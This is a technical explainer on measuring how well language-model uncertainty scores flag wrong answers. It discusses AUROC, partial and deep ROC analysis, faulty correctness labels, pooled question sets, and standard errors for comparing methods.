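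| Half of the ranking | AUROC inside the half | Group value |
|---|---|---|
| A, most uncertain (W W W C C) | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| A, least uncertain (C C W W C) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| B, most uncertain (C W W W W) | 0 | 0.64 |
| B, least uncertain (W C C C C) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

B's top half has the worst possible AUROC, even though four of its five answers are wrong. The AUROC within that half compares the four wrong answers only with the one correct answer, which ranks above them. It leaves out the four correct answers in the other half, which all rank below the wrong ones.

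The two halves of A contain only 12 of its 25 pairs. The other 13 pairs have one answer in each half, so the two AUROCs aren't enough to recover the full 0.68. Carrington and colleagues considered this "local" statistic and rejected it for that reason.

An ordinary AUROC inside a subgroup makes more sense when something other than the score defines the subgroup. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) uses a second model to predict for whom a cardiovascular risk score ranks well. In a health survey, the score's AUROC was 0.88 in the half for whom the second model predicted better ranking and 0.78 in the other half. Comparing AUROCs within subgroups still omits pairs that span the two subgroups, so *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) measures how often a positive case in one group ranks below a negative case in another.

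### What does "balanced average accuracy" mean?

Carrington and colleagues find the pair-counting interpretation of AUROC unsatisfying because doctors make decisions about individual patients, not pairs. A two-point rise in AUROC that comes only from better ranking among low-risk patients might not change any decisions.

Deep ROC analysis interprets AUROC as "balanced average accuracy", the mean of average TPR and average specificity. This is true for the whole curve but adds little, since both averages already equal AUROC. Within a group, the value is generally the plain mean only if the group's FPR and TPR ranges are equally wide. Otherwise, the average taken over the wider range has more weight. In method A's first group, average specificity has 64% of the weight.

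The name also invites a misunderstanding. Carrington and colleagues describe a model with an AUROC of 0.88 as 88% accurate on average. They explain elsewhere that AUROC is not the average of balanced accuracy, which is the mean of TPR and specificity at a single threshold. If we move evenly along the curve, counting horizontal and vertical distance alike, balanced accuracy averages

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\text{AUROC}}{2}.$$

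This value is only 0.69 for their model and 0.59 for method A. It also equals 1 minus the expected loss that Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri derived for users who set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen answer.

### Predicting deaths from sepsis

The first case study reanalyzes results by Wernly and colleagues, who compared four ways to predict death within 96 hours among intensive care patients with sepsis. Of these patients, 32.4% died in that time. One method was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, which used blood gas measurements. The others were logistic regression, blood lactate level, and SOFA, a clinical score for the functioning of six organs.

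| Model | AUROC | High-risk group value | Medium | Low | High-risk average TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lactate | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SOFA | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.39 |

The paper also uses the logistic regression figures as its opening example. The AUROC of 0.82 alone does not show the differences between the three groups, or that average TPR is only 0.67 in the group that matters most to doctors who want few false alarms.

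The LSTM comes first in every group, so deep ROC analysis doesn't change the choice of model, but it does change the apparent size of the LSTM's advantage. Its lead over logistic regression is 6 points in AUROC, 4 in the high-risk group value and 9 in high-risk average TPR. SOFA has its best results in the low-risk group, where it beats both lactate and logistic regression, but Carrington and colleagues consider that the group where performance matters least.

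Two details in the paper look wrong. It describes SOFA's average TPR of 39% as worse than chance, but a random score would average about 17% in this band. It also gives logistic regression an average specificity of 0.40 in the low-risk group, where specificity can't exceed 0.33 because FPR is at least 0.67. Carrington and colleagues calculated these averages from areas that Wernly and colleagues had published, so rounding may have caused the discrepancies.

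The LSTM's group values fit the formula with combined widths. In the high-risk group, its average TPR is 0.76 and its average specificity is 0.94. Their plain mean is 0.85, but the paper reports a group value of 0.89. For the formula to give the reported values in all three groups, TPR would have to rise by about 0.87, 0.07 and 0.05 across them. These rises add up to 0.99, close to the total rise of 1 for any ROC curve.

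### Predicting the return of breast cancer

The second case study is a better example of the value of deep ROC analysis, because the risk groups could have changed the choice of model. Carrington and colleagues used data on 686 German patients to predict whether breast cancer would return within two years of treatment, which happened in 228 of them. They tried 14 models and focused on a support vector machine, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and logistic regression. They divided the curve into six risk groups.

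The support vector machine had the highest AUROC, at about 0.65, but its lead over the random forest and logistic regression was not significant. In the high-risk group, it differed significantly from logistic regression, and from the random forest in both average TPR and group value. The plots suggest that it was better than the random forest in this group. Its high-risk value was about 3% below its overall value, compared with 5 to 6% for the random forest. Someone who cared mostly about high-risk patients would therefore have had a reason to choose it, even though the overall AUROCs did not differ significantly.

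However, the evidence is limited. Each test used a fifth of the data, about 137 patients, which leaves roughly 23 per group, below the paper's minimum of 25.

The group values were also lower than the AUROC in all six groups. Carrington and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset, but the formula is a more likely cause. With combined widths, AUROC is a weighted average of the group values, so the group values on a single curve can't all be lower than the AUROC. They can all be lower if they are plain means. For the LSTM in the sepsis study, the plain means would be 0.85, 0.74 and 0.59, all below its AUROC of 0.88.

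The reported numbers support the same conclusion. The best high-risk results for the support vector machine were an average TPR of 0.229 and a group value of 0.584. If the groups were sixths of FPR, an average TPR of 0.229 would give a group value of at least 0.67 when calculated with combined widths, while a plain mean could easily be 0.58.

Carrington and colleagues also tested whether the group measures could help tune the support vector machine. They searched separately for the settings with the best AUROC, AUPRC, high-risk average TPR and high-risk group value. The best average TPR was between 22.6% and 22.9% in all four searches, so the choice of measure made little difference.

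The journal version, which Carrington and colleagues published in 2022, has three case studies. It also uses separate names for the area ("group AUC") and its normalized form ("normalized group AUC").

### Can a better curve get a lower group value?

Dividing by the combined widths works well for comparing risk groups on the same curve. It is less reliable for comparing two methods in the same group, because a method that catches more errors also has a larger TPR width.

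Among the company's 1,000 answers, method A ranks 30 wrong ones first and 20 near the end. If a new version moves 10 of those 20 up to an FPR of 0.3, the new curve is never lower than the old one, and AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.78. In the first third of the FPR range, average TPR rises from 0.60 to 0.62. But the group value falls from 0.857 to 0.835, because the new version catches the additional errors at a specificity of only 0.7, which lowers the average specificity.

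The same effect seems to appear in real data from the Alzheimer's study. Khalvandi and colleagues compared several neural networks that classify patients from brain scans, cognitive tests and risk factors. The table shows how well two of the networks distinguished healthy people from those with mild cognitive impairment.

| Network | AUROC | Average TPR, FPR from 0 to 0.33 | Group value, same band |
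|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-GCN | 96.3% | 88.8% | 94.4% |
| Spectral-GCN | 92.8% | 83.7% | 94.8% |

Inception-GCN detects more cases on average, and by the end of the band it has detected all of them, while Spectral-GCN still misses some. Yet Spectral-GCN has the higher group value. The order of the two networks also reverses in the study's other two comparisons on the same dataset, which compare Alzheimer's patients with each of these groups.

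The concordant partial AUROC before normalization doesn't have this problem in a group that starts at an FPR of 0. If the group ends at $\beta$, half the sum of the areas works out as

$$\text{partial AUROC} + \frac{1-\beta}{2}\,\text{TPR}(\beta),$$

where $\text{TPR}(\beta)$ is the TPR at the end of the band. Both terms can only rise when the curve does.

The two versions can therefore rank methods differently. In the first third, method A has the higher group value (0.857 against 0.700), but method B has the higher concordant partial AUROC (0.467 against 0.400) because it catches every error by the end of the band.

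This also affects an example in the 2020 paper, which compares the support vector machine with a neural network on the Ljubljana data. The neural network had the higher AUROC (0.860 against 0.848) and the higher partial AUROC in the first third (0.216 against 0.213). The support vector machine had the higher concordant partial AUROC (0.495 against 0.480), which Carrington and colleagues take as a sign that it is better there. But the reported areas imply a group value of about 0.86 for the neural network, against 0.845 for the support vector machine.

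Group values are also hard to interpret in narrow groups at the left end of the curve, where specificity is always close to 1 and has most of the weight. Suppose a method's curve rises in a straight line to a TPR of 30% at the company's FPR limit of 3.2%. Its average TPR in that group is only 15%, but its group value is 0.90. Average TPR is more useful than the group value for a user with few reviewers.

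### Do the groups contain the same answers?

When FPR defines the groups, the high-risk group contains three wrong answers for method A and all five for method B. The correct answers in it can also differ, because each method has its own ranking. Comparing the two methods in the high-risk group therefore means comparing them on different sets of questions. *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves* (2021) makes the related point that one limit on FPR implies different limits on TPR for different curves. Grouping by percentiles of predicted risk gives both methods the same number of answers in each group, but the answers themselves can still differ.

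A group boundary can also coincide with a vertical step in the curve. With fifths of FPR instead of thirds, method B's first group ends at 0.2, where the curve rises from 0 to 1. The first group's value is 0.67 if the rise belongs to it and 0 if the rise belongs to the next group. Under the 2020 paper's rule, such a rise belongs to the group on the left.

If the curve is flat across a whole group, the group has no TPR width and its average specificity is undefined. Khalvandi and colleagues print 0% in such cases, next to group values of 100%. A reader could take the 0% to mean that the network misclassified every healthy patient, when it had already detected every positive case.

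### Software and the choice of a winner

Carrington and Sheikh's *deeproc* is a free Python package that calculates all these measures. Its groups can overlap or leave out parts of the curve, and users can also define them by demographic or clinical categories. For R users, Navarro, Vivo and Franco's *Package 'ROCnGO'* offers measures for restricted ranges of TPR and FPR and cites the 2020 paper.

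Method A performs better in the high-risk group and B performs better in the other two, and neither the table of groups nor the software shows which method is best overall. Carrington and colleagues advise analysts to look at the most relevant groups, at how evenly a method performs across groups, and at the full AUROC, but they give no rule for combining these. Weighting each group's value by the group's width just gives AUROC again. Choosing a single method therefore requires deciding which group matters most. For a user with a fixed limit on false alarms, that is the same decision as choosing a band for partial AUROC.

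## How do faulty correctness labels and mixed question sets distort the result?

Every measure so far, for the whole ROC curve or part of it, treats the correctness labels as true. If a label is wrong, the evaluator counts a caught error as a false alarm, or the reverse.

### How researchers make the labels

Comparing words takes the least computation. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference answer. It divides the length of this series by the length of the reference (recall) and by the length of the answer (precision), then combines the two into an F1 score. Answers that score above a cut-off count as correct.

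If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6. Its F1 is therefore 0.29, and a cut-off of 0.3 labels this correct answer wrong. "Pierre Trudeau" gets 0.5 when the reference is "Justin Trudeau", so the same cut-off labels this wrong answer correct. Researchers also disagree on the cut-off. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists several papers that use 0.5 and others that try values from 0.1 to 1.

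Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that widely used software for computing ROUGE-2 and BLEU can mark a perfect answer as wrong. ROUGE-2 compares runs of two words and BLEU compares runs of four, and the code returns zero if the answer or the reference is shorter than that. Most references in the question sets they examined have only one or two words.

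A second language model can be used to judge correctness. Given the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded, it outputs yes or no for whether the two answers mean the same. This method can recognize paraphrases, but the label may change with the prompt, the choice of judge model, or a repeated call.

No judge can correct for a bad reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious faults in most of them. One question was who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". Another has the reference answer "(Wild) at", probably a garbled "wild cat".

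Multiple-choice questions come with an answer key, so no judge is needed to label the answers. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) inserts each option into the prompt as if the model had written it and computes a confidence score for it. This uses few resources, but the model might never have written some of the options. One question asks in what terms people generally describe climate, and one option is "sand". A score that is low for "sand" may still be high for the model's own, more plausible mistakes. The method also can't test a score that has a single value per question, such as semantic entropy, because the right and wrong options for each question would tie. If every question had the same number of options, AUROC would always be 0.5.

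Generated tasks don't need references written by people. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) introduces SALT, a benchmark of tasks such as multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and translating DNA sequences by a fixed rule. A program computes the whole answer in advance, and each element the model writes must exactly match the element in the same position.

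Even this involves a choice, because if the model leaves out one element, the later ones shift and may all count as wrong. Amit and colleagues accept this because a value in the wrong place is often as bad as a wrong value. Results on such tasks also carry over only partly to other questions. SALT's ranking of confidence scores by AUROC had a correlation of 0.68 with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but agreed only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions.

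### What random label errors do

Suppose half of the answers in a test are wrong, each label has the same probability $q$ of being mistaken, and the mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score. Let $A$ be the true AUROC. If we pick one answer labeled wrong and one labeled correct, there are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability $(1-q)^2$. The score orders the pair correctly with probability $A$.
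- Both labels are mistaken, with probability $q^2$. The pair is really the other way round, so its order looks correct with probability $1-A$.
- One label is mistaken, with probability $2q(1-q)$. Both answers are then really wrong or both really correct, and the order looks correct half the time.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-q)^2A + q^2(1-A) + q(1-q) = A - q\,(2A-1).$$

When 10% of labels are wrong, an AUROC of 0.80 falls by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to 0.74. A perfect score's AUROC falls to 0.90, and a random score's stays at 0.50. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the same formula, and Amit and colleagues find the same average shift and confirm it with simulations.

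Tests with few wrong answers suffer much more. Santilli and colleagues give a formula for any error rate, which simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \left(A-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)(a+b-1),$$

where $a$ is the share of answers labeled wrong that really are wrong, and $b$ is the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct. The table applies it to a score with a true AUROC of 0.80.

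| Labels mistaken | Error rate 50% | Error rate 20% | Error rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The values in the last column are low because correct answers mislabeled "wrong" outnumber the real errors. If 10% of the labels for the company's 1,000 answers are mistaken, 95 correct answers are labeled "wrong", along with 45 real errors.

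Random errors shrink the differences between methods but don't change their expected order, as long as $a+b$ is above 1. The formula describes an average over many tests, and in a single test a little noise can reorder methods that perform similarly. It is therefore consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that adding unbiased noise to the labels changed the ranking of six confidence scores.

Amit and colleagues also work out the worst case, in which an adversary chooses which labels to change. On a balanced set, AUROC can then shift by up to about $2q$, whatever its true value. If 10% of labels are wrong, the shift can be as large as about 0.20.

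Labeling errors can make a flawed score look perfect. For example, a score might rank 100 answers, from most to least uncertain, as 5 correct, 45 wrong, 45 correct and 5 wrong, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. If only the first five and last five answers are mislabeled, the measured AUROC rises to 1. This case is extreme, but a labeling method that tends to make the same mistakes as the score also inflates the AUROC.

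### When length biases both the score and the label

Answer length can cause such shared mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers and 100 long ones, half of each group is wrong, and the uncertainty score is the answer's length. With accurate labels, the score's AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose ROUGE-L marks 20 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong because of their extra words. Only 10% of the labels are mistaken, but 70 of the 120 answers labeled wrong are now long, compared with 30 of the 80 labeled correct. The measured AUROC rises to 0.60. For a score that treats short answers as more uncertain, it would fall to 0.40.

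To look for this effect in practice, Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven ways of labeling correctness, on four question sets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They prompted the models to answer in a short but complete sentence. The table shows rank correlations for some of the methods, with each score treated as confidence, so a higher score means more certainty.

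| Confidence score | With answer length | With ROUGE-L labels (cut-off 0.3) | With a judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probe trained on ROUGE-L labels | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probe trained on a judge's labels | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The probability of a whole answer is a product of token probabilities, so it falls as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L's F1 also falls with length, so the two agree well even though this probability is a poor predictor of which answers the judge accepts. Perplexity averages over tokens, which removes most of the dependence on length, and it looks worse than chance with ROUGE-L labels.

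The first probe seems to have learned largely to detect long answers. Researchers who trained and tested it with ROUGE-L labels would get a good AUROC and might not notice this. Answer length alone was competitive with the uncertainty methods when the labels came from word overlap, but it ranked last when they came from a judge.

Four people checked each of 450 answers from one of the models to find out which labels to trust. Santilli and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.83 to 0.86 between annotators and 0.80 to 0.85 between the judge and the annotators. For labels based on ROUGE-L's F1, kappa with the annotators was 0.45 to 0.47 at a cut-off of 0.1, about 0.2 at 0.3, and 0 at the popular cut-off of 0.5.

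Santilli and colleagues recommend using language-model judges after checking them against human labels for each new task. This is sound for short factual questions, but their human check covered only Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was a larger Qwen2.5 model. They warn that a judge that also helps compute the uncertainty score could share its errors. They also suggest that stated confidence and a judge's verdict might both depend on writing style, which would be harder to detect than a shared dependence on length.

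ROUGE-L's recall does not depend on the length of the answer, and its agreement with human judgments was 0.71 to 0.75. But a model could raise its score by listing several candidate answers, since the wrong ones wouldn't lower recall.

### Choosing a favorable label

If the ranking depends on the labels, researchers can pick the labels that suit their method. To measure how much this could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 uncertainty scores ranked in the top three across combinations of model and question set. They did this first with an average over several judges and then with the most favorable labeling method.

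| Uncertainty score | In the top three, average of judges | In the top three, most favorable labels |
|---|---|---|
| Least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the most likely answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Changing the cut-off alone can change how confidence scores rank. When Liu and colleagues varied it on CoQA, one score moved between the top and the bottom of the ranking.

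In one study, answer length ranked in the top three in 31% of cases even with several judges, whereas Santilli and colleagues found that it ranked last. Length may therefore carry some real information about errors in some settings. The two studies used different models, question sets and prompts, so neither result settles whether it does.

The first remedy Ielanskyi and colleagues propose is to compute AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

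Averaging AUROC across judges makes the result more stable, but labeling errors still pull it toward 0.5. If three judges each make independent errors on 10% of a balanced set, each judge's labels lower a true AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74, and the average is still 0.74. A majority vote would mislabel only 2.8% of the answers, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Neither approach removes a bias that all the judges share. Liu and colleagues add that ignoring disagreement among judges could introduce a selection bias. For example, dropping the disputed answers would probably leave an easier test.

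Another remedy is to use tasks with exact checks, such as code that must pass unit tests or text that must satisfy stated constraints. A text can satisfy the constraints without resembling the reference at all. On the constrained texts, most judges failed to reproduce the ranking from the exact check. Only the largest came close, and only with a prompt adapted to the task.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also test whether uncertainty rises for unanswerable questions or for passages with shuffled words. These labels are exact because the researchers know which inputs they altered or chose as unanswerable. But a score can rise when words are shuffled and still fail to detect wrong answers to ordinary questions. Averaging probabilities over the length of the answer helped with shuffled passages and hurt in nearly every other setting.

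Finally, they combine the results with Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players. Each experiment counts as a game between two methods, and the method with the higher AUROC wins. Combining results this way makes it harder to highlight only the favorable ones, but a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2.

### Why bands of low FPR are fragile

A few mistaken labels can greatly distort the left end of the ROC curve. Suppose a score catches 60% of errors with no false alarms, but 5% of the answers labeled correct are wrong. If these mislabeled errors are as easy to catch as the others, the score also flags 60% of them. The evaluator counts those flags as false alarms, so the FPR appears to be 0.6 × 5% = 3%.

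Method A from the earlier examples catches 60% of errors before its first false alarm. The table shows how its results change if 5% of the answers labeled correct are really wrong, all the answers labeled wrong are wrong, and the hidden errors are spread evenly among the other errors.

| Measure for method A | True labels | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Average TPR, FPR up to 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
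| Average TPR, FPR up to 10% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Average TPR, FPR up to 3.2% | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Average TPR, FPR up to 1% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

AUROC hardly changes, but the result in the narrowest band falls by five sixths. Even a perfect uncertainty score would get only 0.10 in that band, because one in twenty of the answers labeled correct would rank among the real errors. Any score that catches at least 20% of the errors before its first false alarm would get the same 0.10, so the band no longer separates such methods.

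The company's model is wrong only 5% of the time, so the judge could miss that many errors only by missing nearly all of them. Marking correct answers as wrong is more likely to matter. If the judge does this to 2% of the 950 correct answers, it adds 19 false errors to the 50 real ones. A perfect score could then reach a TPR of only 50/69, or 72%, before it flagged any correct answers.

Researchers can reduce the distortion by checking some labels by hand. For an FPR limit of 3.2%, checking about 30 answers labeled correct from the top of each method's ranking would address most of it. They should combine the lists from all the methods and apply the corrected labels to every method. If they checked only their own method's false alarms, they would remove its apparent mistakes and leave those of its rivals.

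### Mixing question sets

Even with perfect labels, AUROC can mislead if a test combines easy and hard questions. Suppose an easy set and a hard set each contain 100 answers, with error rates of 10% and 90%, and a score is 0 for every easy-set answer and 1 for every hard-set answer. All the answers within a set tie, so each set's AUROC is 0.50.

The pool contains 100 wrong and 100 correct answers, which make 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, the wrong answer comes from the hard set and the correct one from the easy set, so the score ranks them correctly. In another 1,800 pairs, both answers come from the same set and tie. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking, which adds 900. The remaining 100 pairs are in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is therefore 9,000/10,000 = 0.90, although the score doesn't separate wrong answers from correct ones within either set.

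Less extreme mixtures have a smaller effect. With error rates of 30% and 70%, the same score would have an AUROC of 0.70, and with 20% and 40% it would have 0.62. This effect could raise the AUROC of many uncertainty scores without anyone intending it, for instance if harder questions also call for longer answers.

Pooling question sets can also lower AUROC. A score that perfectly separates right from wrong answers within trivia and within mathematics may still need a different threshold for each. If every mathematics answer scores lower than every trivia answer, the two sets are the same size, and half the answers in each are wrong, the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

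The same issue arises inside long answers. Amit and colleagues distinguish macro-AUROC, which pools the elements of all answers, from micro-AUROC, which compares only elements of the same answer. A model can have a high macro-AUROC because it is less confident throughout its harder answers, even if its confidence doesn't show which parts of an answer are wrong. For single elements, such as one number in a matrix, many models had a micro-AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. A user deciding which number in an answer to check needs micro-AUROC. Pooled results are more useful for choosing which of many answers to check.

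Pooling is therefore reasonable if users will face the same mixture of questions, since knowing that a question belongs to a hard type helps them decide which answers to check. But they may already know the type, so a useful baseline gives every answer the error rate of its question set. In the first example, this baseline would also get an AUROC of 0.90, which would show that the uncertainty score added nothing beyond identifying the question set.

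### Comparing models of different accuracy

Random label errors lower AUROC more when few answers are wrong, so they alone can make a more accurate model's uncertainty score look worse.

Some other measures have the opposite fault and favor accurate models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) study metacognition, here meaning a model's ability to judge its own knowledge. They ask a model a trivia question in one conversation and, in a separate one, ask whether it knows the answer. The obvious measure is agreement, which is how often "yes" goes with a correct answer and "no" with a wrong one. Like accuracy, agreement is misleading when errors are rare, because a model can score well by always replying yes.

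Park and colleagues therefore use a measure from psychology called $d'$. If we treat "no" as a flag, it is

$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(\text{FPR}),$$

where $z$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. It is 0 at chance, and they regard about 1 as moderate. The TPR, FPR and AUROC in the table follow from their published figures, with AUROC calculated from the yes and no replies alone.

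| Model | Accuracy | Agreement | TPR | FPR | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 91% | 12% | 3% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 85% | 23% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 82% | 48% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned for this task | 51% | 70% | 69% | 29% | 1.02 | 0.70 |

Gemini 3 Flash has the highest agreement and the lowest $d'$, because it replied yes to 96% of the questions, including most of those it got wrong. GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have almost the same $d'$ but different AUROCs. AUROC is computed directly from the yes and no replies, whereas $d'$ is meant to correct for how readily a model says yes. That correction assumes the underlying confidence follows bell curves. Park and colleagues also compute AUROC from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which avoids both the assumption and the single threshold but requires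 access to the probabilities.

Both measures still depend on which errors a model makes. Gemini 3 Flash got only about 7% of the questions wrong. If some of those errors come from faulty reference answers like those in TriviaQA, the model may have been right to reply yes in those cases.

Better models may also make fewer of the errors that are easy to detect. Method A ranked ten answers as W W W C C C C W W C. Suppose an improved model answers the first three questions correctly and gives those answers the lowest uncertainty scores, while nothing else changes. The order becomes C C C C W W C C C C, and AUROC falls from 0.68 to 0.50. Yet users are better off, because the new model makes only two errors before any review, whereas with the old model they had to review three answers to get down to two errors.

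A similar effect could explain a result from SALT, where mistaken labels can't be the cause. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning improved accuracy by about 78% in relative terms but lowered AUROC. The size of the drop is unclear, since they report 23% in the main text and a median of about 5% in an appendix. They conclude that reasoning makes models less able to distinguish their own errors, but it may also have removed the errors that were easiest to spot. Comparing AUROC on only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong would help separate the two explanations.

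Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, offer a more general account of why a score based on the model's behavior can work in one setting and fail in another. They prove that

$$\left|\text{AUROC}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{I}{2\pi(1-\pi)}},$$

where $\pi$ is the error rate and $I$ is the mutual information between the score and correctness, meaning how much the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If $I$ is 0.01 and half of the answers are wrong, AUROC must lie between 0.36 and 0.64. At an error rate of 5%, the same information allows anything from 0.18 to 0.82.

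They also construct a case in which entropy fails almost completely. A model chooses between a correct and an incorrect response that differ at one decisive point, and the rest of each response is routine. Both responses have the same entropy, so it can't distinguish them. The case proves that such failures are possible but doesn't establish how common they are.

Their experiments show how much results can vary. The table gives the AUROC of the probability of the whole answer.

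| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ (science) | PopQA (obscure subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Srey and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of information about correctness, but an AUROC as low as 0.33 suggests a reversed score, as Gemma 3's 0.334 on school mathematics did. They trained a small network on labeled answers to convert each score into a probability of being correct. For Qwen-3-4B on PopQA, this raised AUROC from 0.33 to 0.69, even though the network's only input was the original score. Under the bound, a score with little information about correctness must have an AUROC near 0.5, but a score with an AUROC near 0.5 can still be informative, for instance if both very high and very low values indicate errors.

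## How large must a difference in AUROC be to count?

Even with perfect labels, a method's AUROC would change if the model answered a different sample of similar questions, so a lead of 0.01 over another method may be due to chance. The standard error measures how much AUROC typically varies between such samples. An interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured AUROC contains the long-run value for about 95% of samples.

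### Counting both classes

Hanley and McNeil give the standard error of an AUROC of $A$ as

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_C-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_C}},$$

where $n_W$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers. $Q_1$ is the probability that two random wrong answers both rank above one random correct answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random wrong answer ranks above two random correct ones. Researchers can estimate both from the data. For planning a study, Hanley and McNeil suggest $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$, which hold exactly if the scores follow exponential distributions and nearly hold for several other shapes.

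With 500 answers, 150 of them wrong, and an AUROC of 0.80, $Q_1$ is 0.667 and $Q_2$ is 0.711. The three terms in the numerator are 0.16, 3.97 and 24.82, which add up to 28.95. Dividing by 150 × 350 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.023, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.85.

Most of that uncertainty comes from the wrong answers. At this AUROC, the squared standard error is roughly $0.071/n_W + 0.027/n_C$, and the first term makes up 86% of the total.

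| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 250 | 0.020 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 150 | 350 | 0.023 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 50 | 450 | 0.039 | 0.72 to 0.88 |
| 50 | 950 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 25 | 475 | 0.054 | 0.69 to 0.91 |

Adding 500 correct answers to a test with 50 wrong ones barely improves the precision of the AUROC estimate. The size of the smaller group, here the wrong answers, matters most, and a paper that reports only that it used 1,000 questions leaves it out.

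Correct answers can also be the scarce class. In *Does the Ranking Hold?*, Mittal and Mittal (2026) tested four detectors on two small models that run on ordinary devices. Each model answered 200 trivia questions, but one got only 12 right and the other 5. The AUROC intervals were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. Semantic entropy came last on the first model (0.691, interval 0.499 to 0.859) and first on the second (0.892), and Mittal and Mittal conclude that the ranking "actively inverts". The intervals are too wide to support this, since all four detectors on the second model lie within 0.036 of each other. The rank correlation between the models is −0.80, but with four methods a random order gives a correlation that low or lower one time in six.

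The symmetric interval also fails when AUROC is close to 1. With 10 wrong answers, 190 correct ones and an AUROC of 0.98, it would extend to 1.04. Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that estimates near 1 are skewed toward 0.5, and they recommend an asymmetric interval for them.

### Two methods, one set of answers

If two methods each have a standard error of 0.023 and researchers test them on separate sets of answers, the gap between them has a standard error of 0.033. It would have to be about 0.065 to exclude zero. Researchers usually test uncertainty scores on the same answers, though, and a sample with many confident errors lowers both AUROCs together. The gap varies less than either value alone. Hanley and McNeil dealt with this case in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983). If the two AUROCs have a correlation of $r$ across samples,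 then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2}.$$

| Correlation | Standard error of the gap | Gap needed to exclude zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 0.8 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.011 | 0.021 |

For 500 answers with 150 errors, a difference in AUROC of 0.01 almost certainly doesn't count, and a difference of 0.03 may count, depending on how similarly the methods score the answers.

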